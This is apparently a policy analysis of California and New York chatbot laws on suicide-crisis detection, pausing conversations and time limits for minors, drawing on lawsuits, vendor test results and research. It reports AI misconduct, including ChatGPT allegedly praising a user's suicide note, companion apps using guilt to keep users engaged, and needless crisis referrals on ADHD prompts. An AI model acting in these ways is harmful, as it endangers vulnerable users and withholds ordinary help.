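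OpenAI has reported large improvements since the Raines sued, but its figures are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) put the reliability of its latest models at over 95 percent in a set of challenging long conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that safe responses had improved by 50 percent in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, but gave no starting rate. If the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, well below 95 percent. The most likely explanation is that the later test was much harder. An operator can evidently get very different figures for the same weakness by changing the test, which is a problem for any law that relies on the operator's own figures.

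Adam's Law addresses this weakness. According to the text that GovBuddy reproduces, an operator may not turn memory on by default for users aged 16 and 17 without controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures. The statute suggests limits on conversation length as one such control.

### What the laws count as a crisis

SB 243 requires an operator's protocol to include a referral to crisis services "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". This wording is very broad. It does not mention intent, timing or seriousness, so it arguably covers a woman who says she harmed herself ten years ago.

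SB 243's trigger also depends on what the user expressed, whether or not the operator noticed. A company that missed a clear statement would have to argue that the law requires it only to maintain a protocol, not to apply it without error. New York's 2025 law is less strict because it requires only reasonable efforts at detection.

AB 1988, the stalled California bill, defined a "credible crisis expression" as a user's statement that "reasonably indicates" an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged by "contextual analysis rather than keyword detection alone". Unlike SB 243, the bill would have covered threats of violence.

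But the bill did not specify how much context an operator had to consider, which could be the rest of the message, the whole conversation or months of chats. It also required "a statement", so the man who lost his job and gave away his dog might never have met the definition. It is also unclear whether an image like the last one Adam Raine uploaded would have counted.

AB 1988 originally relied on the chatbot to detect a crisis. The April 2026 amendments, as reproduced by GovBuddy, instead required the operator to run a monitoring system. This change was clearly an improvement, because the chatbot's own model may be failing in a long conversation, so it makes sense to have something else monitor it.

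Adam's Law requires an operator's protocol for children to always provide timely support with a clear referral to a crisis service. A stronger duty, to notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line, begins when the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The statute does not define "credible" or "imminent". Anthropic's published protocol suggests a practical reading. When someone reports a concern about a user, the company assesses how specific and imminent the risk is. A teenager who has named a time for a suicide attempt would meet both criteria more easily than one who says that life is pointless.

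The table applies the three triggers to messages a 15-year-old might write. No court appears to have interpreted any of the texts, so these are only plausible readings.

| What the user writes | SB 243 | AB 1988 | Adam's Law (stronger duty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hurt myself last year but I've stopped" | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| "I wish I could fall asleep and not wake up" | Probably covered | Arguable | Probably not covered |
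| "I'm going to kill myself tonight" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "I'm going to hurt my brother when he gets home" | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| "My main character dies by suicide. Is the chapter too sad?" | Probably not covered | Covered only if the context suggests real intent | Covered only if the operator finds a real threat |

Recognising that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts is much easier than predicting whether they will act on them. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. Most of those studies followed people for years, so they don't show that a statement about tonight is useless for prediction. But a rule that uses the word "imminent" requires the operator to predict what someone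 will do, and experts are not good at predicting suicidal behaviour.

The two newer texts also give operators an incentive to keep their detectors weak. Under AB 1988 the duties would have started when the operator's system detected something, and the stronger duty in Adam's Law starts when the operator "determines" that a threat exists. An operator with a poor detector would therefore have to act less often than one with a good detector. AB 1988 required a monitoring system but set no minimum for how well it had to work. A legislature could fix this by tying the duty to what a reasonable operator would have recognised.

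### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) puts the first figure at about 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

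The estimate is based on signs in text rather than diagnoses. It does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since a product with that many users will include many who were already struggling. OpenAI warned that its figures might change materially as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of something so rare.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate. According to Common Sense Media, ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users as of September 2026. If the rate has stayed the same, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week.

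### How well chatbots respond

In October 2025 OpenAI also used an automated grader to test an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The grader rated 91 percent of the replies as compliant with the company's rules, up from 77 percent for the version released in August. Human clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose conversations on which models tend to fail, so the remaining 9 percent is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

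OpenAI found that clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply about mental health, emotional reliance or suicide was desirable. A score of 91 percent therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's interpretation of good practice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of later results in *GPT 5.5*, arguing that the tests check whether a reply broke the company's policy, when what matters is whether it helped or harmed the person.

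The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports significant gains on conversations where danger emerges gradually. OpenAI says the model also refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. Together these results are encouraging, because a model can easily improve on safety tests by refusing more requests of every kind.

Anthropic's results vary considerably with the format of the test. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that involved clear risk, Learn Anthropic reports. In multi-turn conversations, the same model responded appropriately 86 percent of the time and the older Opus 4.1 only 56 percent, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*. The multi-turn test also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and avoids being overbearing, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference.

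More recently, *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94 percent on multi-turn suicide and self-harm conversations, compared with 64 percent for Opus 4.6. It attributes the improvement to updated graders. If so, part of the 30-point gain may reflect a change in grading.

Outside researchers have mostly studied older models. McBain and colleagues (*Psychiatric Services*, 2025) asked 13 clinicians to sort 30 suicide-related questions into five levels of risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the three middle levels. Gemini was much less likely than the others to answer directly, even for harmless questions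 about statistics or treatment.

Pichowicz and colleagues (2025, *Scientific Reports*) tested 29 chatbot apps, including some sold for mental health support, with messages that expressed increasing suicidal risk. None met their full criteria for an adequate response, and about half met a looser standard. Many failed to give the right emergency number for the user's country.

Both studies used scripted messages, which can't reproduce a relationship that develops over months. Some newer benchmarks get closer by having a language model play a person at risk, with a history and a personality. Another model grades the chatbot's replies against a checklist that clinicians wrote. These simulations are cheap to repeat after every update, but a simulated teenager may reveal her distress more clearly or quickly than a real one would.

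Common Sense Media has found that chatbots handle explicit talk of suicide better than they used to. But in November 2025 it reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions affecting young people (Common Sense Media, 2025). A later assessment found that Claude showed crisis resources when testers signalled danger, and kept to that response when they pushed back or changed the subject (Common Sense Media, 2026).

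### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media published its most detailed test in October 2026. It had run a set of prompts on teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in July and August, and it ran them again after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August to compare the results. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in response to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

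| Subject | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

Referrals to a professional or a general medical resource can also be useful. ChatGPT offered a hotline or one of these referrals 77 percent of the time before the launch and 74 percent after. The share of replies encouraging the child to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. In many of the replies without a hotline, ChatGPT therefore detected a problem but gave a milder response. For suicide and self-harm, however, where a hotline is the obvious resource to offer, 12 percent of replies in each period offered no resource.

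ChatGPT also referred teenagers to crisis resources unnecessarily. It did so for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists thought none of them called for a referral. Because ChatGPT gave too many referrals on one subject and too few on others, no single adjustment to a threshold would fix both problems.

Replies also became less likely to contain a question, which may have made detection harder. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 serious prompts contained one, often about whether the child was in physical danger. Afterwards, only 13 percent did. Clinicians ask such questions to learn how urgent a case is. A chatbot can ask them too, whereas a classifier can only use what the user has already volunteered.

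The testers also tried to find out what triggers an alert to a parent. They created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four teenagers who explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. None of the new accounts produced an alert. Two accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four. Two of those alerts came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, both within the hour.

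Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI's partial explanation was that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, but only some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that. The conclusion is plausible, though it is based on only four alerts. If it is correct, OpenAI has built the kind of detection that seemed to be needed in the Raines' case, which responds to months of accumulated flags, but it works badly for a child who discloses a crisis for the first time.

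Users may be able to erase even that history. One tester described signs of psychosis, then said it had been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but still recommended that she talk to an adult.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that its before-and-after comparison has limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the new teen settings may not have caused the differences. The group also did not calculate how consistently its reviewers agreed. These problems weaken the claim that the product got worse more than they weaken the finding that it missed about a quarter of the referrals that psychiatrists thought necessary.

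### Why most warnings could be wrong

Crises are rare among hundreds of millions of users, so even a very good detector will produce many false warnings. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A worked example shows the scale. The error rates below are assumptions, not measurements of any real product:

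- ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, and 0.15 percent of them, or 1.2 million, are in crisis. This treats OpenAI's estimate as exact, and everyone it counts as truly at risk.
- The detector has a sensitivity of 95 percent, meaning that it flags 95 percent of the people in crisis.
- Its specificity is 99 percent, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99 percent of everyone else.
- It makes one decision about each user each week.

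The detector finds 1.14 million of the people in crisis and misses 60,000. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 798.8 million users, or about 8 million people. Only one in eight of the roughly 9.1 million people flagged is in crisis.

Changing the specificity makes an enormous difference.

| Specificity | People in crisis flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
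| 99% | 1.14 million | 8 million | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1.14 million | 800,000 | 59% |
| 99.99% | 1.14 million | 80,000 | 93% |

Real systems may do worse than the table suggests, because a classifier that scores every message has many chances to be wrong. If a user who is not in crisis sends 100 messages a week, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 with independent errors, she has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one false flag that week. Specificity would therefore fall from 99.9 percent per message to about 90 percent per user per week.

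Requiring two signs of crisis before a pause, as AB 1988 did, can in theory greatly reduce wrong flags. If an independent check with the same accuracy followed each flag in the first example, wrong flags would fall from 8 million to 80,000, and the system would still find 90 percent of the people in crisis. But errors on the same user are seldom independent. Whatever made the system wrongly flag a crime novelist once will probably make it flag him again.

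Flags for delusions would be wrong more often than flags for suicidal planning, even at the same assumed accuracy, because signs of delusions are only about half as common by OpenAI's estimates. Only about one in 16 flags for delusions would be right.

### What error rate a law could set

None of the five American statutes appears to set a minimum detection rate. A legislature that wanted one would have to avoid defining it as overall accuracy. In the worked example, software that never flagged anybody would classify 99.85 percent of users correctly, a higher share than the detector that finds 1.14 million people in crisis.

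Requiring a minimum sensitivity is a better idea. Common Sense Media uses a threshold of 95 percent for the five most severe harms, and ChatGPT for Teens fell short on three of them. But an operator could meet a minimum sensitivity by flagging everyone, so the law would also need to limit false alarms.

These rates are also difficult to measure. An operator can check whether the users it flagged were really at risk, but it doesn't know whom it missed. It would have to estimate sensitivity on conversations that clinicians had already labelled, and the result would depend on how hard those conversations were to classify. SB 243 requires operators to report annually how many crisis referrals they issued, but that count doesn't measure the system's accuracy.

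Missed crises and false alarms harm different people. When a detector misses someone, the user and their family bear almost all of the harm, and the company bears some of the cost only if they sue. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. An unneeded hotline number is a small annoyance, although Common Sense Media warns that teenagers who see too many may stop reading them. It is more serious if a stranger reads a private conversation, or if someone calls a parent who is the source of the user's problems. Nurses, novelists, recently bereaved people and others with good reasons to write about suicide would receive a disproportionate share of false alarms.

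False flags also take up reviewers' time, and a backlog of them can delay the response to a real one. Spending two minutes on each of the 9.1 million weekly flags in the first example would take about 7,600 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it receives.

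### Whether a mandate rewards over-flagging

Technology companies argue that a legal duty to detect crises would push operators to flag too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed AB 1988 unless it was amended. In a June 2026 statement, the association said that the bill's definition of a credible crisis expression could capture speech unrelated to a crisis, and that vague standards would expose companies to expensive lawsuits (CCIA, 2026). A company that can be sued for missing a crisis, but not for a false alarm, has good reason to lower its threshold for flagging.

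Operators do have this incentive, but commercial pressure works against it. Users dislike interruptions, and an operator that wrongly flags 8 million people every week annoys those customers. The Raines allege in their complaint, which concerns a time before any of these laws applied, that OpenAI did too little in response to its flags.

There is also little sign so far that SB 243 has caused a large increase in referrals. The law had been in force for more than six months when Common Sense Media began its tests from accounts in California, and ChatGPT mentioned hotlines less often in the second round than in the first. The ADHD results do look like over-flagging, but replies about depression almost never mentioned a hotline. Evidence from one product is weak, and companies may become more cautious after the first large judgment.

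How accurate a detector needs to be depends on what the law requires after a flag. If one flag in eight is correct, showing a crisis line to eight people to reach the one who needs it seems clearly worthwhile. Blocking eight conversations or alarming eight families would need a much stronger justification. A legislature could therefore require a sensitive detector for referrals and a more specific one for intrusive measures. Adam's Law comes close to this by reserving its stronger duty for credible and imminent threats, but it sets no limits on error rates, so each operator decides how many children its detector may miss.

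## Requiring a chatbot to pause or end a conversation

Stopping a chatbot's replies is a much more intrusive response to a flag than showing a phone number. The Raines asked a court to order it, and California's AB 1988 would have required a version of it for users of any age. "Ending the conversation" often refers to several different measures, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

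| Measure | What happens | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | The chatbot declines to answer one message | Rephrase the question or carry on talking |
| Changing the subject | The chatbot replies but steers away from the topic | Bring the topic up again |
| Pausing | All replies stop for a fixed time or until a condition is met | Wait, contact a person or open another product |
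| Ending | The conversation accepts no more messages | Start a new one, unless the operator also blocks the account |

Refusing and changing the subject are trained behaviours of the language model, so they can fail as any trained behaviour can. The application pauses or ends a conversation, and does so reliably once triggered. Software can also enforce a refusal. OpenAI says its classifiers automatically block replies they identify as breaking the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who aren't logged in. The user can still send another message after a reply is blocked.

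In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse. It told the models not to use this ability when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A user whose conversation Claude ends can start a new one immediately. The Raines wanted this tool used when a user is at risk of self-harm, which is a situation where Anthropic chose to withhold it.

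### How OpenAI's instructions changed

The Raines' lawyers make OpenAI's written instructions central to their case. In *News Alert* (2025), a summary for journalists, they say the company "twice dismantled" its suicide safeguards before Adam died, both times to increase engagement.

Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, quotes an instruction for conversations about self-harm from guidelines dated July 2022: "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'" Fortune (2023) described the same guidelines as telling ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content in general. The quoted instruction applied to single answers and would not have ended a conversation, because a user could keep typing after a refusal.

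The first Model Spec (OpenAI, 2024), published on 8 May, instructed the model to give users space to feel heard when discussing mental health, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources. It added that the model "should not change or quit the conversation". The model could still refuse requests, and a separate rule barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that these rules contradict each other. They are compatible in principle, because a crisis counsellor follows both on every call by staying on the line and not helping the caller die. But following both is hard for a language model, because talking to someone for months gives it many more chances to give a dangerous answer.

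The plaintiffs' dates are also less certain than their summary suggests. OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to self-harm with supportive, empathic language, more than a year before the supposed reversal. OpenAI also stated in the May 2024 document that it had not yet used the Spec in that form. The document came out five days before GPT-4o launched, so it may not describe how the company trained the model Adam used. OpenAI's internal training records could settle this if the case reaches trial.

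The lawyers date the second change to 12 February 2025, when OpenAI published a new edition. They say OpenAI kept the instruction not to quit but removed suicide from the list of fully disallowed content, and told the model only to "take care in risky situations". Ostrovsky confirms the removal but notes that the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm remained elsewhere in the document. The press summary doesn't mention that rule, which makes the change look larger than it was.

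The lawyers then point to what happened to Adam's use of ChatGPT. In January he was having a few dozen chats a day, 1.6 percent of them containing self-harm language. By April he was having 300 a day, 17 percent of them with such language. The timing fits the theory that the February text made ChatGPT more dangerous, but it would also fit a boy whose illness was getting worse and who turned to the chatbot more as it did. (Seventeen percent of 300 is about 50 a day. OpenAI's system flagged just over 20 messages a week by then, so the lawyers' count of self-harm language must be much broader than the company's.)

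OpenAI has since revised the instructions again, without returning to the 2022 approach. The February edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said some kinds of content call for "refusal or extra caution". In the October edition, the company changed this to "refusal or safe completion", meaning a reply that helps with the harmless part of a request and leaves out the rest. In December 2025 it added principles for teenagers, after the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI says the model should take extra care with under-18s over self-harm and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

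In May 2026, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to refuse a request when earlier messages reveal a harmful intention, de-escalate and guide the user towards support. OpenAI says ChatGPT stays in the conversation because it can offer a "supportive space" and encourage people to contact friends, family or a professional. This aim is reasonable, but it also suits a company that benefits when people keep using its product.

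### The PAUSE Act

Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, in February 2026. The latest text, dated 14 April and reproduced by GovBuddy, would have worked as follows:

1. The operator publishes a policy on how it responds to a "credible crisis expression", and runs a system that monitors conversations for them.
2. When the system detects one, the chatbot immediately warns the user. The warning acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek human support and displays ways to reach 988. It also says that a second such statement within 72 hours will start a pause. The conversation then continues.
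3. If the system detects a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot stops producing conversational replies. The user sees another supportive message, the 988 links and an explanation that the pause will last until a person has reviewed the chat.
4. A human moderator, who must be an employee or agent of the operator, reads the statement in context, decides what to do under the published policy and records the reasons. The options include lifting the pause, suspending the account and notifying a contact or the authorities.

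The operator could not describe the pause as a punishment or tell the user how much of a risk it thought they posed. From 2028, it would have had to report its pauses to the state every year.

According to BillTrack50's summary (2026), the bill as introduced required a 20-minute pause after a second or escalating statement, but no human review. It also set no 72-hour window, so a statement made weeks after the first might have counted.

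AB 1988 had broad support in the Assembly, where the two policy committees approved it 14–0 and 16–0, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. *Bill Analysis* (2026), prepared for the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, recommended supporting it. The bill reached the Senate on 21 May, but Pellerin then had three scheduled committee hearings cancelled. The legislative record lists the cancellations on 12, 22 and 26 June. California's legislative rules normally allow a bill three hearing dates in a committee, and the record labels the third hearing "final". No Senate committee appears to have voted on the bill before the two-year session ended, and it never reached Newsom. Reviving the idea would require a new bill.

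### One conversation under both versions

Suppose that Maya, an invented 24-year-old, confides in a general assistant covered by the bill, and that its system detects each statement correctly.

| Time | What Maya does | February version | April version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11:00 pm | Says she wants to kill herself | Supportive reply with 988 details and notice that a pause may follow | Supportive warning with 988 links and notice of what a second statement will trigger |
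| 11:10 pm | Says she means it | 20-minute pause begins | Pause begins, with no fixed end |
| 11:30 pm | Tries to write again | Replies resume | No replies unless a moderator has already acted |
| Tuesday, 9:00 am | Tries again | Conversation continues as normal | Still no replies if nobody has reviewed the chat |
| Friday, 9:00 am | Says again that she wants to die | Probably another 20-minute pause | Another warning only, since more than 72 hours have passed |

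The April version fixes a serious problem with the original, under which the chatbot could have paused Maya's conversations every night for a month without anyone at the company knowing. But it also creates a new one. The original pause was crude, but Maya would have known when it would end. The April version sets no deadline for the review, so an operator with too few moderators could leave her without a reply all night, or all weekend, and still comply.

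The 72-hour window also makes a pause depend on how close together a user's statements are, rather than how serious they are. Someone who every fourth day expressed a credible intention to die would receive a warning each time but never a pause. Someone who said the same thing twice in ten minutes, perhaps because the chatbot asked if she meant it, would be shut out. The bill doesn't specify whether an answer to the chatbot's own question counts as a new statement, so an operator might train its model not to ask.

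The bill also leaves unclear how much of the product would stop. It prevents "the companion chatbot" from replying, which might leave Maya free to open a new chat. The Assembly committee that analysed the bill in April described it as pausing the account, which seems closer to the bill's purpose. Either way, she could sign out and use a different assistant.

AB 1988 would probably have paused Adam Raine's conversations if it had been in force, because with more than 20 messages flagged a week, some must have been less than 72 hours apart. Some of those messages might not have met the bill's definition, which is narrower than what a classifier flags. But two qualifying statements within 72 hours would have been enough for a person to be shown the chats, which the family alleges never happened in time.

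### The case for stopping the replies

The best argument for a hard stop is that a paused chatbot cannot encourage suicide or answer questions about methods. This argument does not depend on clinical research, and it is strongest when the model has already started to fail, because asking a failing model to handle the situation better is unlikely to help. The Assembly committee's list of alleged harms includes the case of Zane Shamblin. ChatGPT allegedly talked with him for four hours on the night he died, praising him and his suicide note. If the allegation is accurate, stopping that conversation early would have prevented hours of harmful replies, whether or not it changed the outcome.

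The bill's findings state that suicidal moments often involve acute distress and rumination (going over the same painful thoughts repeatedly) rather than a settled intention, and that "time-based pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity". They attribute this to crisis counselling research but don't name any.

Some research suggests that a short delay can matter. Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt. This is partly why measures that physically separate people from lethal means are among the best supported in suicide prevention. A pause in a chat only delays the next message and doesn't separate anyone from physical danger, so this evidence supports a pause by analogy.

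The evidence on rumination is also indirect, and it supports arguments both for and against a pause. In *Effects of Rumination and Distraction on Naturally Occurring Depressed Mood*, Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow (1993) had people spend eight minutes either focusing on their feelings or thinking about things outside themselves. Those who were already low became more depressed after focusing on their feelings and less depressed after the distraction. A chatbot that keeps discussing somebody's despair may well resemble the first task. But the distracted participants had something else to think about, whereas AB 1988 would have given Maya a mostly silent screen. She might keep ruminating alone throughout the pause.

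Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a Californian provider that runs crisis lines and sponsored the bill, relied on a different claim. It told the Assembly committee that timely human intervention can significantly reduce risk, "often within minutes". This supports connecting people to a counsellor, so a pause helps only if it leads them to one, and users can ignore the 988 links during a pause as easily as before it.

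### The case for staying in contact

Someone in danger may have nobody to talk to except the chatbot. A pause would have cut Sophie Rottenberg off from ChatGPT, the only place she had chosen to confide. Under the April version, it would also have brought her words to a person's attention for the first time. Whether the pause would have been worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly that person would have read them.

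Studies of human services generally favour keeping contact. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould et al., 2007) found that intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call among 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better without the call.

An old randomised trial tested very light continued contact. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) studied 843 patients who had left hospital after a depressive or suicidal crisis and had declined further treatment. Half received short, friendly letters at least four times a year for five years. Fewer of them died by suicide, with a clear difference in the first two years. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results. The letters also came from a real person who remembered the patient,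 and a chatbot's reply may not have the same meaning.

Research on the abrupt loss of care is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Suicide Rates After Discharge From Psychiatric Facilities* (Chung et al., 2017) combined 100 studies and found a suicide rate of more than 1,100 per 100,000 person-years in the first three months after discharge, over twice the average across all follow-up periods. Losing daily support may contribute. But hospitals admit people because they are at very high risk, and many are still unwell when they leave, so the figure can't show that ending contact caused the deaths.

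The closest evidence on chatbots comes from products that shut down or changed. Banks (2024), in *Deletion, Departure, Death*, surveyed 58 users of the companion app Soulmate as it shut down, and some described the loss as a bereavement. These users had volunteered and were losing a companion permanently. A 20-minute pause is a much smaller loss, although it may not feel that way to a user who doesn't know when it will end. No published trial appears to have compared pausing a chatbot with continuing the conversation when a user is suicidal.

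Users can also avoid a pause by hiding how they feel. AB 1988 would have encouraged this, because its first warning told people what would happen if they expressed such feelings again. In *"It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide"* (Blanchard and Farber, 2020), about 70 percent of 66 therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists gave fear of involuntary hospitalisation as a reason. Losing access to a chatbot is a much milder consequence, so fewer people would presumably lie to avoid it, but the warning could still have reduced the disclosures the bill depended on.

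A user might instead move to a product with fewer safeguards. This seems likely for some people, since anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model (one whose files are free to download) without any monitoring. Better evidence of such movement comes from American states that required pornography sites to check ages, which Lang and colleagues (2025) studied in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for the largest that did not rose by 48 percent. However, someone attached to a particular chatbot may be less willing to switch than someone looking for pornography, which many sites supply.

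The Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that AB 1988 was too prescriptive and could stop providers from adapting their practices as guidance changed. That criticism is fair for the numbers, because neither 20 minutes nor 72 hours appears to come from a study. It is less convincing as a reason to do nothing, since a legislature could let a health agency adjust the numbers and require operators to publish what happens after each pause.

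On this evidence, legislators have a good case for stopping the model's replies once it has begun to give dangerous ones, but a weak case for leaving the user without support. An operator could do the first without the second by replacing the model's replies with messages clinicians wrote in advance, keeping a crisis line button on the screen, and telling the user when a person would respond. AB 1988 came close to this design but left out the last part. The Raines' demand for automatic termination, at least as their complaint words it, includes none of these measures.

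### Time limits in the California laws

A time limit ends a session regardless of what the user has said, so it avoids detection errors. California's first rule of this kind only requires a reminder, which a teenager can dismiss and carry on. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

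Adam's Law replaces this with default limits for everyone under 18 from July 2027. According to the text on GovBuddy, a child may spend up to one hour in a continuous session with a companion chatbot, and two hours a day across all the companion chatbots the operator controls. Only a parent can change the limits, and only if the child's account is linked to the parent's. Under the default limits, a child would never see SB 243's reminder, because the session would end two hours before it was due.

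The law doesn't define a continuous session. If a five-minute break starts a new one, a child could use up the daily allowance in little more than two hours. The daily limit also applies to each operator separately, so a child could spend two hours with ChatGPT and then two more with Gemini.

Ending a session may not restore safeguards that have weakened during a long conversation. The law lets 16- and 17-year-olds return to a stored conversation. The application would then send the model the same long transcript, including any bad replies, and the safeguards could be as weak as before the break. Starting a new conversation would address that problem more directly than a time limit.

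The limits also make no exception for a crisis. Suppose a 15-year-old first mentions suicide 58 minutes into a session. The operator's crisis protocol applies, so she must receive a referral, but the statute doesn't specify whether the chatbot may keep talking to her after the hour is up. A cautious operator might cut her off two minutes later. Legislators could easily write an exception that kept the crisis messages and the connection to a helpline available, and the law doesn't seem to forbid operators from keeping them available voluntarily.

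A two-hour daily limit would very probably have reduced Adam Raine's use by April, because he would have had to send a message every 24 seconds to fit his 300 a day into that time. In January, when his lawyers count a few dozen chats a day, the limit might never have applied. On any day, he could still have discussed suicide within the permitted time.

On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom also signed a social media law that restricts features rather than time spent. Companies must either stop offering tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay to under-16s or keep those users off the platform, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Adam's Law also takes a little of this approach by requiring reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often.

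That provision may matter more than the hour limit. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and in experiments these tactics made adults stay considerably longer.

### What studies of heavy chatbot use have found

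*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is the largest controlled study of everyday chatbot use. It followed 981 adults for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the study did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so it does not show that an hour of use is harmful.

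But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and the study's controls for how participants felt at the start can only partly rule this out. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, far below California's limits, and none were children.

Other trials have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot temporarily eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Participants given access used it for an average of more than six hours over the trial, and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting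 list. Because staff supervised the conversations, the trial is a poor guide to the effects of an unsupervised companion app, but it does suggest that what a chatbot says matters at least as much as how long someone talks to it.

No trial appears to have tested a limit of one or two hours on children's use of chatbots. Legislators chose these limits without direct evidence, as they often must with a new product.

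### What limits on games and social media achieved

Soft limits have mostly done little. In 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for under-18s, which teenagers could pass by entering a code. Their use fell only from roughly 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR obtained from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company in 2024. A simple reminder may do no better. When an online casino showed slot-machine players a message after 1,000 consecutive games, nine times as many stopped as before, but that was still only about 1 percent, according to Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) in *Is "Pop-Up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective?* OpenAI suggests breaks during very long sessions, but it doesn't appear to have published how many people take them.

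Limits that people choose for themselves work better. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave some of their roughly 2,000 adult participants a tool for limiting their own use of social media and similar apps. The tool reduced that use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. But these volunteers wanted help with self-control, and a 16-year-old whose chatbot shuts down after an hour may not want a limit.

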